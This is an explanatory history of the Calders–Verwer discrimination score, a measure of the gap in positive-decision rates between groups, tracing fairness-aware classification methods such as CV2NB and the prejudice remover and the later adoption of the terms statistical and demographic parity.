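# The Calders–Verwer discrimination score and its adoption as a measure of demographic parity

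## Measuring discrimination as a difference in acceptance rates, 2008–2010

The Calders–Verwer discrimination score, or CV score, measures how unequally two groups fare in a set of yes-or-no decisions. It equals the share of a favoured group that receives the desirable decision minus the share of a protected group that does. If a bank grants loans to 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the score is 0.15. If the two shares are equal, the score is zero. The calculation needs only each person's group and outcome, so it works equally well for decisions made by loan officers and by computer programs. The computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used the score in a 2010 paper, and a Japanese research group later named it after them.

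The programs at issue are classifiers, which assign each case to one of a few classes, such as "grant" and "refuse". An analyst builds a classifier by running a learning algorithm on a training set of past cases labelled with their classes. The algorithm learns to predict the label from the other recorded facts about a case, called its features. One of those features may be a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the decision should not depend. The usual notation is S for the sensitive attribute (S=1 for the favoured group, S=0 for the protected group), X for all the other features, and Y for the outcome (Y=1 for the positive outcome).

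### Learning from biased decisions

Calders and his co-workers were concerned with training sets whose labels should not be accepted uncritically. If a bank's staff have rejected women for years without good reason, the bank's records contain those rejections as labels, and a classifier that predicts the labels accurately will reject women too.

A little earlier, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini of the University of Pisa had shown in *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008) that deleting the sensitive attributes from the data is not enough when other background knowledge is available. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), the longer version of that work, illustrates this with a made-up example. Suppose 25% of people in New York City fall into a lender's bad-credit class, but 95% of people in one neighbourhood do, and census data show that 80% of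 the neighbourhood's residents are black. Of every 100 residents, 95 have a bad rating and only 20 are not black, so at least 75 of the 80 black residents, or about 94%, must have a bad rating. Black people in that neighbourhood therefore get the bad rating at some 3.7 times the citywide rate, even though the lender never recorded anyone's race. The Pisa group called the measure used here extended lift, and it is a ratio of two rates.

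They aimed to find discrimination in existing records. In *Classifying without discriminating*, a conference paper from February 2009, Kamiran and Calders instead tried to prevent it by training a classifier that does not repeat the bias in its training records. Their method, "massaging", changes the fewest training labels needed to remove the bias from the data and then trains a classifier on the altered data.

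Doing this requires a second measure besides accuracy. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, so when those labels are biased, a classifier that reproduces the bias scores well.

### The score and statistical independence

The second yardstick was the difference in acceptance rates:

CV score = P(Y=1 | S=1) − P(Y=1 | S=0)

Here P(Y=1 | S=1) is the proportion of positive outcomes in the favoured group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the protected group has the higher proportion of positive outcomes.

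*Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) illustrates the discrimination score with ten job applicants. Four of the five men get the job, as do two of the five women. The acceptance rates are 0.80 for men and 0.40 for women, so the score is 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Dividing the women's rate by the men's instead gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.5.

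The word "independency" in that title points to the reason for choosing the difference. Two quantities are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, and for two groups and two outcomes a score of zero is exactly that condition. To see this, write *a* for the favoured group's acceptance rate, *b* for the protected group's, and *q* for the favoured group's share of the population. The overall acceptance rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Independence requires the proportion of people who are both favoured and accepted to equal the product of the two separate proportions, and the discrepancy is

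P(Y=1, S=1) − P(Y=1) P(S=1) = *qa* − *q*[*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*] = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

As long as both groups have members, *q*(1 − *q*) is above zero, so the discrepancy is zero if and only if *a* = *b*. The other three combinations of group and outcome have the same discrepancy, apart from its sign. For the ten applicants, the discrepancy is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals 0.25 × 0.40. The equivalence depends on having two groups and two outcomes. With a third outcome, such as a place on a waiting list, two groups could have equal acceptance rates but very different rates of outright refusal.

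Researchers now use the terms demographic parity and statistical parity for the condition in which every group receives the positive outcome at the same rate. Software packages later named the gap in rates between groups after these terms.

Calders's group also used independence to repair training sets, a method they called reweighing. Half of the ten applicants are women and six of the ten were hired, so if sex and hiring were independent, hired women would be expected to make up 30% of the table. They make up only 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. By the same rule, each rejected woman gets a weight of 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. In the weighted table, each sex has three hires and two rejections, so the score is zero. This does not guarantee that a classifier trained on the weighted data will also have a score of zero.

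### Who used the difference first

The formula predates the 2010 paper after which the score is named. It appears in a December 2009 workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, who called the quantity "dependency" and credited the idea of making predictions independent of the sensitive attribute to the earlier paper by Kamiran and Calders.

Outside the Eindhoven group, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) introduced a collection of discrimination measures in the same year, in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*. The measures are based on existing norms and regulations and can be computed from a table of group against decision. Their later comparison of such measures, *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012), includes "risk difference", which is the protected group's refusal rate minus the unprotected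 group's. Since a refusal rate is one minus an acceptance rate, risk difference equals (1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*) = *a* − *b*, which is the CV score with the same sign.

Legal comparisons of rates are much older. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the US Supreme Court held a hiring practice illegal because its results differed by race, even though the employer had not explicitly decided by race. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, US laws and courts mainly use the ratio of selection rates, the EU Court of Justice has given more weight to the ratio of refusal rates, and UK law mentions the difference. The difference in rates therefore has no single inventor, and the Eindhoven work is better known for making it a target that a learning algorithm must meet.

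Acceptance rates of 0.80 and 0.40 give the same difference as rates of 0.45 and 0.05, but the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.11. Pedreschi and colleagues prove that all their measures identify the same situations as putting the protected group at a disadvantage, but the measures rank the severity of those situations differently. Using 1,000 German credit records, the researchers ranked situations by the ratio of refusal rates and kept the top thousand. That list left out a situation with a risk difference of 0.364, although 0.199 would have been enough to make the top thousand by risk difference.

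### Naive Bayes and the Adult dataset

Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, tried to drive the score to zero in one particular kind of classifier. (The paper won a Test of Time Award ten years later, as TU Delft announced in *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).)

Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying how common the class is by how common each of the person's feature values is within it. *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (Verwer and Calders, 2013) gives an example with 100 people, 30 of whom have a high income. A third of the high earners are women and a third have only a high-school education. Among low earners, the shares are 43% and 57%. For a woman with a high-school education, the product for "high" is 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.033, and the product for "low" is 0.7 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.172.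 Dividing 0.033 by the sum of the two products gives a 0.16 probability of a high income, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier outputs "low". The method is called naive because multiplying is correct only if the features are independent within each class, which they seldom are.

The test data were the Adult dataset, 48,842 US census records with fields such as age, education, occupation and marital status. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and about 11% of the women do, so the recorded labels have a CV score of 0.19. The dataset stands in for records of decisions, such as a bank's decisions on loans, although nobody decided these incomes in that way.

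*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) reports that when Calders and Verwer trained naive Bayes on these data, the discrimination score of the predictions rose to about 0.34, and that it was still 0.28 with sex removed from the training data.

A classifier can be more unequal than the records it learned from, which Kamishima and colleagues attribute mainly to Occam's razor. Learning algorithms tend to keep general patterns and drop rare, specific ones, and women with high incomes are the rare case here. Naive Bayes does not discard patterns outright, but its independence assumption limits how well it can represent a combination of features that identifies high-earning women in particular. The assumption also leads it to count some evidence more than once. In the training records, 85% of high earners are men, against 61% of low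 earners, so being male multiplies the odds of "high" by about 1.4 and being female by about 0.4. Occupation and family role carry some of the same information, and naive Bayes multiplies it in again as if it were independent.

The score also depends on the classifier's threshold. A classifier that uses only sex might give every man a 30% chance of a high income and every woman an 11% chance. The score in the data is 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels everyone "low" and its score is 0. With a threshold of 0.2, it labels every man "high" and every woman "low", and its score is 1.

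Verwer and Calders ran into the threshold problem when they repeated the experiment with a standard software package. The percentages below are calculated from their counts on the 16,281 records of the Adult test file.

| Labels | Share "high", everyone | Men | Women | CV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the data | 23.6% | 30.0% | 10.9% | 0.19 |
| Naive Bayes, usual threshold | 15.1% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 0.14 |
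| Naive Bayes, threshold lowered | 24.0% | 31.7% | 8.5% | 0.23 |
| The same, trained without sex | 24.0% | 31.2% | 9.6% | 0.22 |

The score first fell from 0.19 to 0.14, but the classifier was also assigning far fewer positive labels, and the gap between two groups shrinks when positives are scarce for everyone. When Verwer and Calders lowered the threshold to restore the original share of positives, the score was 0.23. A fair comparison of two classifiers by CV score therefore has to hold the number of positive decisions fixed. The increase from 0.19 is much smaller than the increase in 2010, probably because the 2010 experiment had cut numerical features such as age into categories. With the share of positives restored, the score in both experiments is lowest in the data, highest with the full model, and only slightly below that high with sex removed.

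With the lowered threshold, the classifier also mislabeled high-income women more often than high-income men, giving the label "low" to 54% of the women and 32% of the men.

### Why removing the sensitive attribute fails

The gap persists even after sex is removed from the data. This is called the redlining effect, after the practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods where many members of minorities lived. In Adult, occupation and family role indirectly indicate sex, much as neighbourhood indicated minority status. Verwer and Calders replaced "wife" with "husband" in the family role field so that it would not give sex away directly, but this made little difference.

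Kamishima and colleagues explain formally why deleting the sensitive attribute from a model does not guarantee a score of zero. In their account, the outcome is Y = X + noise and the sensitive attribute is S = X + other noise, with the two noises independent. Once X is known, S adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Deleting S ensures only this conditional independence given X, whereas a score of zero requires independence across the whole population. There, Y and S both depend on X, and they are closely correlated if the noises are small.

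Verwer and Calders object that deleting every feature that correlates with sex, as well as sex itself, throws away too much. Occupation, for example, correlates with sex but is also a legitimate and important consideration in a loan decision. They add that a classifier trained without the sensitive attribute still discriminates, but in a more concealed way, and is extremely difficult to correct without that attribute.

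### Three classifiers

All three of Calders and Verwer's methods use the sensitive attribute. The simplest keeps a single naive Bayes model and changes the probability of a positive decision for each group. The 2013 version uses separate thresholds, so a woman might need a probability above 0.1 and a man one above 0.6. This can bring the discrimination score to zero, but the model is still trained on men and women together, and features that act as proxies for sex still influence its predictions.

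The two-naive-Bayes method (CV2NB) deals with this by training one model on the men and another on the women. Everyone in each group has the same sex, so occupation cannot serve as a clue to it. The two models still start from different base rates of high income, so the method then needs an adjustment.

The third and most ambitious method assumes that each person has an unrecorded true label that is independent of sex, and that discrimination then altered some of these labels at random within each group. Verwer and Calders illustrate the idea with 50 men, 40 of them with high incomes, and 50 women, 20 of them with high incomes. To equalise the groups without changing the total, ten of the high-income men must have a true label of "low" and ten of the low-income women a true label of "high", which gives both groups a rate of 0.6. The method estimates which ten in each group using expectation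 maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and refitting the model to them. It doesn't change the labels of high-income women or low-income men, since that could only widen the gap.

CV2NB did best of the three on both the artificial data and the census records, reaching a discrimination score of zero with high accuracy. Its result on the artificial data is a little surprising, because the hidden-label model generated that data. The hidden-label model did worse because expectation maximisation, the method used to fit it, had difficulty converging, and later rounds often produced solutions that were less accurate and more discriminatory than earlier ones.

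### The CV2NB adjustment, step by step

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, set out the adjustment as an explicit algorithm. It works on four counts from the training data, the numbers of men and women with positive and with negative labels. These counts determine the base rate in each of the two models. The rest of each model, which links features to labels, does not change.

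1. Classify the training data with the current pair of models and compute the CV score of the predicted labels. If it is zero or less, stop.
2. Count the positive predictions and compare the total with the number of positive labels in the original data.
3. If there are too few positives, move some weight in the women's counts from negative to positive. The amount is 0.01 times the count of men with negative labels.
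4. Otherwise, move some weight in the men's counts from positive to negative. The amount is 0.01 times the count of women with positive labels.
5. Recompute the base rates from the new counts and go back to step 1.

The Adult training file illustrates the step sizes. In it, 1,179 women have high incomes and 9,592 do not, while 6,662 men have high incomes and 15,128 do not. If the first pass produces too few positives, step 3 moves 0.01 × 15,128, or about 151, from the women's negative count to their positive count, raising their base rate from 10.9% to 12.4%. If it produces too many, step 4 moves about 12 from the men's positive count to their negative count, and their base rate falls only from 30.57% to 30.52%. After the first pass, these counts are model settings and no longer represent real people.

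Both moves lower the score. Step 2 makes whichever one brings the total number of positive decisions back towards its original level. This keeps the total roughly constant, which matters to a bank that does not want to lend more or less than before. The total can still end somewhat off because the stopping test depends only on the score. The original loop could also fail to end, so Kamishima and colleagues added a check that cancels the last move and stops the loop as soon as any count would turn negative.

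Six of the ten job applicants were hired. Equalizing the acceptance rates while keeping that total means hiring three of the five applicants in each group, so one man loses the job and one woman gets it.

That man's case shows the difficulty with the whole approach, which Verwer and Calders faced in the results of their simplest method, the use of separate thresholds. After they had brought the score to zero on the Adult dataset, the classifier wrongly labelled 17% of high-earning women and 54% of high-earning men "low". Judged by the recorded labels, the method had shifted the disadvantage from women to men. They answered that the recorded labels were themselves suspect. They assumed that discrimination had occurred at random and that the total number of positives was right, which meant that 690 women in the test file deserved a better label and 690 men a worse one. Measured against labels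 corrected in this way, the error rates were 53% for women and 54% for men. But the correction assumes that men and women would have earned high incomes at the same rate without discrimination, as does a target of zero for the CV score. Verwer and Calders conceded that this assumption is "not always realistic" and that several countries prohibit positive discrimination of this kind. They still thought such discrimination a lesser evil than blindly applying an uncorrected classifier.

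## How the measure came to be called the CV score, 2011–2018

Calders and Verwer called their measure a discrimination score. The name "Calders-Verwer score", or "CV score", comes from *Fairness-aware learning through regularization approach*, a paper that Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Jun Sakuma wrote for a December 2011 workshop on privacy in data mining. They used the name again in their 2012 conference paper, and other researchers adopted it from them. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) credit the name to Kamishima's group but spell it "Calder-Verwer". They also take the absolute value of the difference, so their version does not show which group is favored.

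The 2012 paper uses "unfairness" where earlier work had "discrimination", for two reasons. In data mining, "discrimination" often means classification, which makes a phrase like "discrimination-aware classification" confusing. The techniques also have uses unrelated to discrimination. For example, the writer Eli Pariser had complained that Facebook skewed its friend suggestions by political conviction without his permission, and a recommender could use the techniques to ignore political conviction. Naming the score after two people also kept the word "discrimination" out of it, though the paper doesn't give this as a motive.

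Kamishima later used more general terms. In 画像センシングシンポジウムの *SSII2023 [TS2] 機械学習と公平性* (2023), his slides for a tutorial at a Japanese symposium on image sensing, he calls the condition of equal rates "statistical parity" and writes out the difference in rates without naming it.

### Mutual information as a rival index

Kamishima and colleagues distinguished several sources of unfairness. Past decisions may have left wrong labels in the training data, or too few records of a minority that a bank refused without assessing. They called this negative legacy and thought it hard to correct without outside information, such as a small set of fairly labelled cases. A classifier trained on limited data may also be more unfair than its data, which they called underestimation. They chose to attack a third problem, indirect prejudice, meaning statistical dependence between the outcome and the sensitive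 attribute. A non-zero CV score is a sign of exactly this dependence, but they measured it with mutual information:

I(Y;S) = Σ P(y,s) ln [P(y,s) / (P(y) P(s))]

The sum runs over every combination of outcome and group. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if outcome and group were independent. The total is the average amount of information that a person's outcome gives about their group, or the other way round.

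For the ten job applicants in the earlier example, with acceptance rates of 0.80 for men and 0.40 for women, the mutual information is 0.086. Swapping the two rates changes the CV score from 0.40 to −0.40 but leaves the mutual information at 0.086, because mutual information has no sign. Mutual information also depends on more than the gap between the rates. Acceptance rates of 0.45 for men and 0.05 for women also give a CV score of 0.40, but their mutual information is 0.119.

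Mutual information is zero exactly when outcome and group are independent. With two groups and two outcomes, they are independent exactly when both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes, so the CV score is zero in the same cases.

However, mutual information approaches zero faster than the gap *a* − *b* does. When the gap is small, mutual information is roughly *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)], where *q* is the favoured group's share of the population and *p* is the overall positive rate. If *p* stays the same, halving the gap cuts mutual information to about a quarter. Mutual information can therefore be very small even when people would notice the gap.

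### The prejudice remover

The method in the 2012 paper adds a penalty to logistic regression, a standard classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Kamishima and colleagues gave each group its own set of weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−L + ηR + (λ/2)‖w‖²

L is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the recorded labels. The last term is a routine safeguard against extreme weights. R is the prejudice remover, an estimate of the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, multiplied by the number of records. The penalty has no effect at η = 0, and a larger η makes predictions more independent of the sensitive attribute but less accurate.

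To compute R, the algorithm averages the model's predicted probabilities over each group and over everyone, then compares the averages. The 2011 version approximated each group's average with the prediction for a person with the group's average features. Kamishima and colleagues report that this approximation was poor.

They tested the method on the 16,281 records of the Adult test file, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the records, testing on the remaining fifth, and averaging the results over the five splits. The last column below gives the mutual information between prediction and sex, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

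| Method | Accuracy | CV score | Rescaled mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.822 | 0.332 | 0.112 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.267 | 0.072 |
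| CV2NB | 0.813 | −0.002 | 0.000004 |

Plain logistic regression roughly reproduced the score of 0.19 in the records, while naive Bayes inflated it, much as it had in Calders and Verwer's experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from how many people each model labels positive. In the group's later experiment on Adult, naive Bayes labelled 32% of people "high" and logistic regression 18.5%.

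The prejudice remover worked as intended, but at η = 30 it had almost no ability left to pick out high earners. Its accuracy was 0.769, while a classifier that labelled everyone "low" would reach 0.764, because about 76.4% of the people in this file have low incomes.

The two indexes also differ on that row. From plain logistic regression to η = 30, the CV score fell by 95%, but the mutual information fell by only about two thirds. Averaging may explain some of the difference. If the CV score was positive in some of the five test parts and negative in others, the values partly cancelled in the mean. This cannot happen with mutual information because it is never negative.

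### Conceded to CV2NB, and claimed against it

CV2NB, which adjusts the base rates of two naive Bayes models until the score is about zero, beat the prejudice remover at η = 15 on accuracy and both measures of dependence. Kamishima and colleagues conceded this, saying that the prejudice remover did better only in accuracy, and only when η was low. They also computed how much dependence on sex each method kept per unit of information about the correct label: 0.21 for logistic regression, 0.16 for the prejudice remover at the best of its three settings, and 0.00002 for CV2NB.

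They claimed two advantages for their own method, the prejudice remover. It can be added to any classifier that models the probability of a label given the features, whereas CV2NB works only with naive Bayes. It can also take account of how strongly each feature is linked to the sensitive attribute. In credit scoring, they argued, CV2NB raises the scores of everyone in the protected group equally, even though some are better able to repay than others. The prejudice remover can rely on features that predict repayment and are unrelated to group. They admitted that when everyone in the protected group has nearly the same ability to repay, the prejudice remover, unlike CV2NB, cannot reduce the dependence without losing accuracy.

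The evidence for the second advantage is weak. Kamishima and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial cases with two features. The first was a random number, and the second was the same number plus 1 in one group and minus 1 in the other. With η set to 150, the weights for one group were 55.3 on the first feature and −53.0 on the second. Kamishima and colleagues took the second weight's smaller size as a sign that the method tries to ignore features linked to group.

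But within each group the two features differ only by a constant, so they give the classifier the same information. According to the published weights, without the penalty one group needed a random number above about 0.5 for a positive label, and the other needed one above about −0.5. With the penalty, both needed one above about 0.25. The method had equalised the cut-offs, which setting a separate threshold for each group would also have done.

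### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

CV2NB outperformed the other methods even though its naive Bayes base was less accurate than logistic regression and its training included no fairness penalty. In a follow-up paper, published online in 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume, Kamishima and colleagues argued that this was because the other methods had made the wrong quantity independent of the sensitive attribute.

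Suppose a model gives half the men a 60% chance of a high income and the other half a 20% chance, and gives every woman a 40% chance. The average is 40% for both sexes, so a penalty that compares averages is zero. With the usual threshold of 0.5, half the men and none of the women get the positive label, and the CV score is 0.50. The averages would match the results only if the classifier drew each label at random with the stated probability, but in practice it gives everyone the more probable label.

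An example from the sequel shows how erratic the result can be. In it, the outcome is independent of group by construction, and the classifier sees only the group and one yes-or-no feature. The feature is present in 40% of positive cases and 30% of negative cases in the favoured group, and in 50% and 20% in the protected group. These figures imply that, at an overall positive rate of 40%, the classifier accepts 32% of the protected group and nobody in the favoured group, for a CV score of −0.32. The score is zero at a positive rate of 50% and 0.62 at 60%.

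The sequel calls independence in the probabilities "model-based" and independence in the labels "actual". A second source of error is model bias, the difference between the real population and the population as the model represents it. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so independence from sex in the model may not hold among real people. CV2NB avoids both problems because its adjustment loop classifies the training records and counts the resulting labels.

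Kamishima and colleagues then corrected the prejudice remover by computing the penalty from each person's predicted label, 0 or 1, instead of the probability. Because labels change in jumps as the weights change, gradient-based optimisation no longer works, and they had to use a slower search. They also tested naive Bayes with a separate threshold for each group. In one version they chose the thresholds to equalise the groups in the model's probabilities, and in the other to equalise them in the decisions. They used a 15,696-record version of Adult and 60,420 Dutch census records, where the task was to predict whether a person has a high-income profession.

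| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult CV score | Dutch accuracy | Dutch CV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.862 | 0.172 | 0.819 | 0.171 |
| Prejudice remover, original | 0.814 | 0.056 | 0.790 | 0.161 |
| Prejudice remover, corrected | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.716 | 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.820 | 0.348 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| Naive Bayes, thresholds from probabilities | 0.820 | 0.160 | 0.808 | 0.346 |
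| Naive Bayes, thresholds from decisions | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.765 | −0.002 |
| CV2NB | 0.825 | 0.000 | 0.757 | −0.003 |

On Adult, the correction lowered the prejudice remover's score from 0.056 to 0.008 and raised its accuracy. The 0.056 makes the original version look fairer than it was, because that version labelled only 5% of people "high", against 23.5% in the data, and so few positives leave little room for a gap. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalty η was 30 for the original and 10,000 for the corrected version. The original couldn't use a much larger penalty, though, because above about 100 it put everyone in the same class.

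The Dutch results are stronger evidence, because equalising the probabilities across groups more than doubled the gap in decisions, from 0.159 to 0.346. The correction also lowered the prejudice remover's accuracy from 0.790 to 0.716.

In a further run on Adult, Kamishima and colleagues set the naive Bayes thresholds by decisions while keeping the original share of positives. Accuracy was 0.825, the same as CV2NB's. This suggests that CV2NB's lead came from counting decisions rather than from how it adjusts its two models.

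All these accuracies were measured against recorded labels, which may be biased. The researchers therefore also built artificial data with two labels for each person, a fair one that was independent of the sensitive attribute and a biased one. They trained the classifiers only on the biased labels. Logistic regression matched 98% of the biased labels and 89% of the fair ones, while CV2NB matched 91% of the biased labels and 93% of the fair ones. So a method that aims for a CV score of zero can be more accurate on fair labels than its accuracy on the biased labels suggests, provided that the fair labels are independent of the sensitive attribute, as they were here.

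The CV score should be computed from the decisions a classifier makes, whatever quantity its training controls. Zafar and colleagues, for example, limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's distance from the decision boundary, because the positive rates are hard to optimise directly. They observed that lower covariance went with more equal rates but could not derive the exact relation, so they judged the finished classifiers by their decisions. For models that output probabilities, *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) reports the gap in positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, and the figure holds only for that threshold.

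## From the CV score to demographic parity difference in benchmarks and software, 2013–2026

Few later papers kept the name that Kamishima's group gave the score, but the difference in rates itself spread widely, mostly under the names "statistical parity" and "demographic parity". Some researchers took it from the Eindhoven group, and at least one team seems to have reached it independently.

### The separate origin of "statistical parity"

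In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) started from a Wall Street Journal report on online advertising, which said that Capital One used a tracking network's data on visitors to its website to decide which credit cards to show them. They wanted a rule that would stop a company from steering minorities towards worse offers. Their main proposal was to treat similar people similarly, using a publicly known measure of the distance between any two people. They compared this with statistical parity, which they thought inadequate on its own.

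Their definition compares how the outcomes are distributed in the two groups:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, and P and Q are the two groups' distributions. Statistical parity holds "up to bias ε" if D is at most ε. With two outcomes, both terms of the sum equal |*a* − *b*|, so D is the absolute value of the CV score. With three outcomes, D includes gaps that the CV score leaves out. For example, a college might accept 40% of each group, put 40% of one group and 10% of the other on a waiting list, and refuse the rest. The gap in acceptance rates is then 0, but D is ½(0 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30.

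The paper cites nothing by Calders, Verwer or Kamiran. The formula is simple enough that two groups of researchers probably found it independently.

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how large the gap can get when a company treats similar people similarly. If the distance between any two people is at most 1, the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the make-up of the other. In one of their examples, 90% of the protected group have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. If people with the same level of credit are 0 apart and people with different levels are 1 apart, 80% of the protected group would have to move, so the largest possible gap is 0.80. A lender produces this gap if it shows its better offer to everyone with good credit, because the offer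 then reaches 10% of the protected group and 90% of the rest.

### Zemel and colleagues join the two lines of work

In *Learning Fair Representations*, which shares three authors with that paper, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) measured a classifier's "discrimination" as the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions, and described this as "a form of statistical parity". They chose accuracy and discrimination as their measures because Kamiran and Calders (2009) and Kamishima's group (2011) had used both. The measure of discrimination therefore comes from the Eindhoven work, but not through the Calders and Verwer paper that gave the score its name. Zemel and colleagues cite that paper only for its method, which they wrongly describe as adding a penalty to the training objective.

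Their own method replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to each of several "prototypes", which are typical points that the algorithm places among the data. Part of the training penalty is

L = Σ |M⁺ₖ − M⁻ₖ|

where M⁺ₖ and M⁻ₖ are the average probabilities of belonging to prototype *k* in the protected group and in the rest. This is twice Dwork and colleagues' distance D, with prototypes in place of outcomes. If a classifier then gives each prototype a fixed prediction between 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' average predictions cannot exceed L/2. An impartial party could thus convert the data once and hand them to several companies, each with its own prediction task.

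Zemel and colleagues describe the result of their formula as a gap in the proportion of positive classifications, but the formula averages predictions defined as numbers between 0 and 1. The two measures agree only if the predictions are first rounded to 0 or 1, which matters when comparing the results with those of other papers. Kamishima's group later showed how far apart the two measures can be.

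Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German credit records, on Adult and on 147,473 patients whose hospital stays they tried to predict. The method kept discrimination very low and accuracy fairly high on all three. They also reused the converted Adult data for a different task, predicting age. Discrimination was more than 97% lower than with a model trained on the raw data, and accuracy was less than 7% lower.

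Their comparison with the prejudice remover is less convincing. They tried values of its penalty η only up to 3, whereas Kamishima and colleagues had needed 15 to bring the CV score on Adult down to 0.05. Unless the two implementations scaled the penalty differently, they never ran the prejudice remover with a strong enough penalty. They also left CV2NB out of the comparison.

### The score as an error rate

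*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses the selection-rate ratio to match US law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The paper cites Calders and Verwer only on redlining, but the difference in rates also appears in its mathematics.

Imagine guessing each person's sex from the decision alone, "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone refused. For the ten job applicants in the earlier example, with acceptance rates of 0.80 and 0.40, the guess is wrong for 20% of the men and 40% of the women. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 0.30. In general,

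balanced error rate = (1 − CV score) / 2

A score of 0 means the decision provides no information about a person's sex, while a score of 1 means the person's sex can be inferred from the decision with certainty.

Feldman and colleagues used this to express the legal 80% rule as a limit on the balanced error rate. If the protected group's acceptance rate is *b* and the ratio is exactly 0.8, the favoured group's rate is 1.25*b*. The gap is then *b*/4 and the balanced error rate is ½ − *b*/8. No single limit on the CV score is equivalent to the rule, because the rule allows a gap of ten percentage points when the protected group's rate is 40%, but only one point when it is 4%.

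Feldman and colleagues use the limit to test a whole dataset. They train classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, and if even the best one has an error rate above the limit, they certify that decisions based on those features will not break the rule. If the data fail the test, a repair shifts each numerical feature until it has the same distribution in both groups, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. To see how much the repair reduced accuracy, they calculated one minus the balanced error rate against the recorded labels. A full repair lowered this from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on the German credit data.

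To compare their results with those of Zemel and colleagues, they defined "Zemel fairness" as one minus the difference in rates, so that a perfect result was 1, as it is for the ratio. They also dropped the absolute value from the difference.

### "Mean difference" and "demographic parity"

Indrė Žliobaitė, who had written several papers with Calders, calls the score the "mean difference" in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) and keeps Calders and Verwer's sign convention. She notes that it is also known as their discrimination score and that it had been the most popular measure in early work, including that of Zemel and colleagues.

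Žliobaitė's survey sorts measures into four types. Statistical tests check whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. Absolute measures, such as the mean difference, give its size. Conditional measures give the part that legitimate factors such as education do not explain, and structural measures count how many individuals are affected. The area under the curve, another absolute measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the favoured group gets a better outcome than a randomly chosen member of the protected group, with ties counted as half. She observes that for yes-or-no decisions this equals ½ plus half the mean difference, or 0.70 for the ten applicants.

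She advised against ratios, partly because they are asymmetric. Swapping the two groups' acceptance rates only reverses the sign of the difference, but it turns a ratio of 0.5 into 2. For unbalanced data she preferred a normalised version of the difference. She wrote that the UK's Sex Discrimination Act states the ratio, while Pedreschi and colleagues had associated UK law with the difference.

The original score covers only two groups. For three or more, Žliobaitė lists three options: comparing every pair, each group with everyone else, or each group with the favoured one. After talking to legal experts, she recommended reporting the largest of the resulting gaps.

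*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "demographic parity", which later became common in software, although Hardt had co-written the paper that defined statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro criticise the condition, then propose comparing error rates instead. The first work they cite for it is labelled "CKP09", which fits the 2009 workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy.

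*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) defines the "demographic parity distance" as the absolute difference in expected outcomes between groups. Its method uses Feldman and colleagues' prediction task in training, where a second model, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the converted data. The adversary could always use the classifier's decision as its prediction, so the best adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity distance.

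*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as synonyms.

### The 2018 benchmark

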